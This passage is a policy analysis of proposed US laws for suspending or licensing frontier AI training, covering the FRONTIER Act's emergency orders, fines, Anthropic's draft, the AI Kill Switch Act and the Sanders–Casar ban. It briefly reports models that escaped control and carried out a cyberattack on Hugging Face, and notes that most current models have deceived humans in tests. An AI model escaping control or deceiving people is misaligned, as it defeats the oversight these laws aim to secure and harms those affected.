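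One clause only adds paperwork, though it resembles a license to train. A large developer may not develop a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, but the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and nobody has to approve it.

A developer has to explain in its safety framework how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally, but not how it decides whether to start or continue training. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks and might try to add a rule for halting a run, but a developer could object that Congress hadn't authorized one. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow."

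The bill does improve on California's incident reporting. Its list of critical safety incidents includes "loss of control" of a model, whether or not anyone is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack.

### An emergency order, day by day

Section 8 of the bill gives the Secretary of Commerce power over training itself. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The first step is a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. Suppose the Secretary sends one to a developer halfway through reinforcement learning, and the developer fights it for as long as it can:

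- **Before day 0:** The Secretary warns the developer and gives it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow this.
- **Day 0:** The developer receives the order, which takes effect immediately and includes a timeline for compliance.
- **Day 10:** This is the last day for the developer to request an expedited hearing, and it does so.
- **Day 40:** The Secretary's deadline for ruling on the request arrives, 30 days after receiving it.
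- **Day 44:** The Secretary issues a final order, with a full written finding.
- **Day 45:** The provisional order would have lapsed on this day if the final order hadn't replaced it.
- **Day 134:** The final order lapses after 90 days, unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding based on the facts at that time.

The Secretary could have less time if the developer asked for a hearing sooner, because a provisional order also lapses seven days after the ruling on a hearing request. For example, if the developer asked on day 1 and the Secretary ruled on day 11, the Secretary would have to issue a final order before day 18.

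Once a developer has asked for a hearing, the Secretary can't issue a final order before ruling on the request. The provisional order lapses on day 45 if the Secretary hasn't ruled by then, and the Secretary can't issue another provisional order unless the facts have materially changed.

An order under the FRONTIER Act stops training for a limited time, after which training can resume if officials do nothing. A clinical hold on a drug trial, by contrast, lasts until the FDA agrees that the trial can resume. Under the Act, a developer could leave its chips idle for 45 days and then resume without having fixed anything. If idle chips cost $5 million a day, the wait would cost $225 million.

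Renewal could be difficult for a similar reason. By day 134, officials would have called the danger imminent twice and would have to do so again after more than four months without a catastrophe. The developer would cite those months as evidence of safety, even though the order may have prevented a catastrophe.

Time limits also protect a developer from a mistaken order. The Secretary must state in the order what would end it, which the NRC didn't have to do when it shut reactors down. The developer can apply at any time to have the order lifted and is entitled to an answer within 14 days.

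### What an order would cover

The Secretary could stop all or part of a run, and could make the restriction depend on specified safeguards. For example, an emergency order might allow reinforcement learning to continue only while two monitoring systems were working. While in force, such an order would be similar to a reactor's operating limit.

An order automatically covers any version of the model that the developer makes by changing its weights, such as by fine-tuning it or merging it with another model. It also covers new models that the developer trains "in substantial part" on the original's outputs or weights. Without these rules, a developer could stop one run and use the model to teach a new one the same abilities.

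Developers often use one model's output to train the next, so this rule could delay a company's whole next generation of models. But it might not cover a new run that starts from random weights and uses the same methods and original data. It also might not cover an earlier checkpoint from the suspended run, since the developer didn't make that checkpoint by changing the later weights. The Secretary could close both gaps by naming those models or checkpoints in the order.

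The order would bind the developer's affiliates and successors, along with anyone who knew about it and helped the developer break it. A cloud company that had received a copy couldn't keep renting out chips for the run without legal risk.

Loose definitions could let a developer argue that Section 8 doesn't reach a model still in training. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a model whose training has used only a third of that may not count yet. The definition also requires that someone has made the model available or used it in commerce. The sponsors clearly meant to cover training, because they list "development" separately from deployment and include companies that have only started a run. A court would probably agree, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding the words "or is being trained."

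The Under Secretary can raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with 10^25 operations, Section 8 wouldn't cover them until Congress changed the law.

### Proving that a catastrophe is imminent

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending."

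The Hugging Face hack was a cyberattack by models that had escaped control, which is the kind of incident the bill covers. But as far as the public knows, it injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. To stop further training, the Secretary would have had to argue that the same models could foreseeably do much more harm. That argument would have been even harder to make about OpenAI's research model with limited internet access in September.

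The bar is lower if only the risk, and not the disaster itself, has to be imminent. Suppose a developer has a model that could help an amateur build a biological weapon, but nobody is known to be trying. The risk is arguably present already, because someone could steal or misuse the model at any time. The developer would answer that "imminent" must mean more than that, or the word would add nothing. The text slightly favors requiring only an imminent risk, but a cautious Secretary might not want to rely on that reading.

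At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The NRC's standard for immediate orders has the same name and is lower than "more likely than not," so the Secretary might win on fairly weak evidence. But the NRC also had strong powers at Davis-Besse and hesitated because it couldn't see the damage, and a model's abilities can be just as hard to see.

The bill would at least help the Secretary learn about dangers. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, and developers would have to report incidents. But the verifier requirement wouldn't apply for about the first year and a half, while Section 8 has no such delay. Until then, the Secretary would depend mostly on developers for this information.

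A developer couldn't challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. It could challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it, which the judge could do only if the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Judges usually defer to agencies on technical questions under this standard, so most of the argument would take place at the Commerce Department, before a hearing officer whom the Secretary could choose.

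### An exclusive power

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block a restriction that bypassed Section 8. These limits would protect companies from conflicting orders from several agencies, and from a president who invents an emergency power to punish a critic.

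But the FRONTIER Act would also remove other tools. Representative Ted Lieu has said that the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models because of their hacking abilities. Such a restriction would be open to challenge under the Act if officials based it on an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might have more freedom to act on less urgent dangers, because the Act's exclusivity clause doesn't mention them, so they might have a reason to describe a danger as less serious than it is.

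The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The section on audits also covers state requirements to get "approval as a condition of" training, so a state probably couldn't create its own training license based on outside assessments. Child protection laws and general laws such as California's Unfair Competition Law would still apply.

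Obernolte argues that the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk while giving developers "clear rules of the road." The argument for one national standard is reasonable, since a training run can't easily follow different rules in each state. But states would have to give up existing laws in exchange for a federal emergency power that a future Secretary might never use.

### The fines compared with what developers spend

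The bill's fines run by the day, so a useful comparison is a developer's daily spending. The threshold for a very large developer is $10 billion in spending over 36 months, or about $9.1 million a day.

The fine for failing to register is $10,000 a day, or about 0.1 percent of the developer's ordinary spending of roughly $9.1 million a day. A disclosure violation costs at most $1 million a day, which would add 11 percent to that spending. Defying an emergency order costs up to $10 million a day, which would more than double it. A developer that kept training through a 45-day order would risk up to $450 million in fines, on top of about $410 million in ordinary spending.

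The burden of these fines depends on a company's size. A developer that spends $1 billion over 36 months averages about $910,000 a day, which is less than even the disclosure fine. A company with annual revenue of $47 billion takes in $10 million in less than two hours.

The developer in the earlier example would lose $300 million by stopping for three months of testing. If only its own framework required the stop, the maximum fine for continuing would be $90 million, the same as under the harshest reading of SB 53. The fine alone wouldn't make it stop, although the attorney general could ask a court to enforce the framework. However, the developer could change the framework first, because the bill, like SB 53, gives it 30 days afterward to publish a justification.

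If the Secretary ordered the stop instead, the maximum fine for those 90 days would be $900 million. The developer would have reason to obey if it thought the chance of paying the full amount was more than one in three. A company that lost $20 million a day by stopping would lose $1.8 billion over the 90 days, so continuing would be cheaper even if it were certain to pay the full $900 million.

If the attorney general showed that a developer had violated an emergency order or was about to, the court would also have to order the developer to comply. Anyone who willfully broke the order could spend up to 10 years in prison. An executive who had received the order couldn't claim to have misunderstood a vague promise, as OpenAI did when the Midas Project accused it of breaking its framework. In the inequality p × F + q × L > C, an order like this makes q high, so almost any American developer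 would stop. It's much less certain that the Secretary would issue the order.

### Anthropic's draft: persuading a judge first

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft AI safety bill on October 16, 2026. The draft has much the same damage thresholds as the FRONTIER Act and also bars other agencies from suspending a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for any order and prove its case there.

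Under the FRONTIER Act, the model would stay stopped while the Secretary and the developer argued, whereas under Anthropic's draft it would stay in use until a judge acted. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within days, so a clear case needn't take long. In an unclear case, Commerce would have to persuade a judge who has no technical staff, using evidence that mostly belongs to the developer.

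The draft as reported lets the government block a model's release or use, so it might not cover training. If so, a developer could continue a dangerous run while the Commerce Department was in court trying to block the release of an earlier version.

Requiring a judge's approval would help guard against political misuse, because the Secretary of Commerce is a political appointee. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary but can overrule that official's technical advice. A president who disliked a company's politics could press the Secretary to suspend its best model for 45 days, and the company would have little recourse before the suspension harmed it. Congress could reduce this risk by letting Commerce stop a run immediately but requiring it to get a judge's approval within, say, 10 days.

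Safety advocates also objected to the draft's evaluators, who would only have to register with Commerce and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act's licenses are meant to prevent that. Anthropic promised to rewrite the draft's language on state laws, which it called "not precise enough," but that wouldn't remove the need to go to court.

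### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want companies to be able to shut down their models before an emergency occurs. Their AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them, according to Lieu's office (*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

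Those companies would need the technical ability to stop a model's operations, cut off users, suspend risky accounts and shut down the whole system. Homeland Security could order a response that matched the threat, from slowing a model to shutting it down completely, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. A company that ignored a shutdown order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum. For a company at the revenue threshold, each day's maximum penalty would equal about 15 days of revenue.

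Developers would have to be able to shut down their systems, so any without a working halt control would have to build one. SB 1047 would have required something similar. Whether this duty would change a training run depends on how the final law defined a covered system. The measures described in July mostly concern models already running with users, and a pretraining run has no users to cut off. A training run in which the model uses software tools is closer to the kind of operation the bill describes.

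Companies would also have to preserve records after an incident, including the model's weights. Investigators would need these to find out what happened. But the developer would then have to keep a copy of a model that had just proved dangerous, so the duty should come with a security requirement.

ControlAI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, and other AI safety groups support the bill. So does the AI Policy Network, whose president, Mark Beall, argued that "brakes are the reason cars go fast." The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could make American AI less competitive.

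### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) is the only one of these bills that would require AI developers to get a license. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

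The threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. By the outside estimates for May 2026, it would have covered about 18 existing models, compared with three under the FRONTIER Act.

The pause is much stronger than an emergency order because officials don't have to find that anything is dangerous. Training stays stopped until the government has set up a Cabinet department, which could easily take more than a year. A president who didn't want the department would have to staff it anyway to restart training, and AI companies would have a strong reason to lobby for its budget. But a dispute in Congress over unrelated spending could also keep every frontier run in the country stopped.

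The charter could be a powerful condition, since a company without one couldn't build advanced AI at all. Its requirements for each run are less certain. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the department's rules would have to make companies submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. If a company only has to submit a plan, it could start training without waiting for an answer. The department's rules could also require approval of the plan, and that choice would largely decide whether the charter affected individual runs.

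### A ban on traits that models already have

The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines partly as a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used "match or exceed." The change matters because current models already match people at many tasks. The ban also covers systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

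A separate ban would have a more immediate effect. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system, even internally, if it displayed any of six "superintelligence precursor" characteristics. The bill defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to the libertarian magazine Reason. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions.

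Reason points out that the sponsors' press release describes today's models as automating research and hacking into computers. By that description, the leading developers already have models the bill would ban. If so, a charter could cover only systems weaker than the current frontier, or systems that developers had stripped of the banned abilities. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. But no one can reliably remove a model's ability to help with AI research without damaging its ability to write ordinary software.

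Supporters could reasonably reply that this is the purpose of the bill. If models can already speed up work on their successors, waiting for a more dangerous version would leave less time to stop. The objection about vague wording is harder to answer. A developer can measure compute before training, but it can't know whether a run will produce a model that "deceives humans," and nearly every current model has done so in some test. The bill punishes both reckless and intentional violations with up to 20 years in prison. An engineer who trains a bigger model, knowing that earlier ones had a banned trait, might count as reckless.

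Some people at the companies want the ban. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). In a statement published before the bill's full text came out, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" because better systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). Casar has said the bill wouldn't pause all AI, but the medical benefits Castro has in mind might depend on the models it would stop.

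The Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the Kill Switch Act, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach."

The four proposals differ most in what happens when officials do nothing:

| Proposal | Trigger | Who must prove what | If nobody acts | Reach into training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce must support its order with adequate evidence | Training continues; after an order, it can resume when the order lapses | Can suspend a run and models derived from it |
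| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce must persuade a federal court | The model stays in use | Described as covering release and use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A system that could cause catastrophic harm | Homeland Security decides that the threat justifies an order | The system keeps running | Requires a shutdown ability; its effect on training depends on the definition of a system |
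| Sanders–Casar bill | 10^25 operations for the pause; any listed trait for the ban | The government need not show danger to keep the pause in force; companies then need a charter | Advanced development stays paused | Stops advanced runs, then licenses developers |

### Constitutional limits

Any of these laws would be challenged in court. A developer's most ambitious argument would probably be that the First Amendment protects training or publishing a model as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that the government couldn't enforce its existing licensing rules for exporting encryption source code. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, so it isn't binding, but developers could still borrow its reasoning. The government would answer that programmers exchange ideas by reading source code but don't read model weights that way,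 and that a training run is more like operating a machine than speaking.

If judges did treat training as speech, a bill's procedure would matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must bear the burden of proof and that a court must decide promptly. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden on the Secretary, but it delays ordinary court review until there is a final order. Anthropic's draft would be the most likely to pass this test.

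Developers would have a weaker case in arguing that the government must give them a hearing before stopping their work. In 1981, in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining*, the Supreme Court allowed federal officials to halt dangerous coal mining at once and hold the hearing afterward, much as a provisional order does.

The Sanders–Casar bill is more open to a vagueness challenge because it relies on criminal penalties, and a criminal law has to tell people what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that depended on whether a crime presented "a serious potential risk" of injury, partly because judges couldn't apply it consistently. A trait that "could lead to" superintelligence seems at least as uncertain, although the bill's list of six traits gives courts something more definite to apply. Congress could fix much of this by having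 the department publish tests and scores for each trait.

Companies might also demand compensation for a long pause, arguing that the government had in effect taken their property. They would have to distinguish their case from *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), in which the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe didn't automatically require compensation. The Tahoe freeze was temporary, while the Sanders–Casar pause has no fixed end date.

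None of these cases involved AI, so predictions based on them are somewhat uncertain. They suggest that Congress has considerable room to license training if it defines the requirements clearly and provides a quick hearing. Mark and Scher similarly think courts would uphold a carefully written approval system.

### Where US policy stands

The federal government doesn't require a license to train a model, and the current administration opposes creating one. A June 2026 executive order rejected mandatory licensing. In early September, the members of the G20, a group of major economies, endorsed principles that advise against new regulators just for AI, according to Forkast. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick co-hosted that meeting, and under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would decide whether to stop a training run.

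That month, President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence "wins." An executive order can't stop Congress from passing a licensing law, but Trump could veto the law, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

The FRONTIER Act has the best prospects of the three introduced bills, since it has sponsors from both parties and requires less of developers than the Sanders–Casar bill. The Sanders–Casar bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control both chambers. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed in August for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and to add rules on containing models. The bill now has no condition that applies before something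 goes wrong, and containment rules could add one. It was still before Congress in late October.

Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In November, Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" for the next Congress against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, and said it might attract Republican votes. Such a bill could affect training more than any emergency power, because developers now use their models throughout their research. But Congress would first have to define recursive self-improvement, which the Sanders–Casar bill mentions only once and doesn't define.
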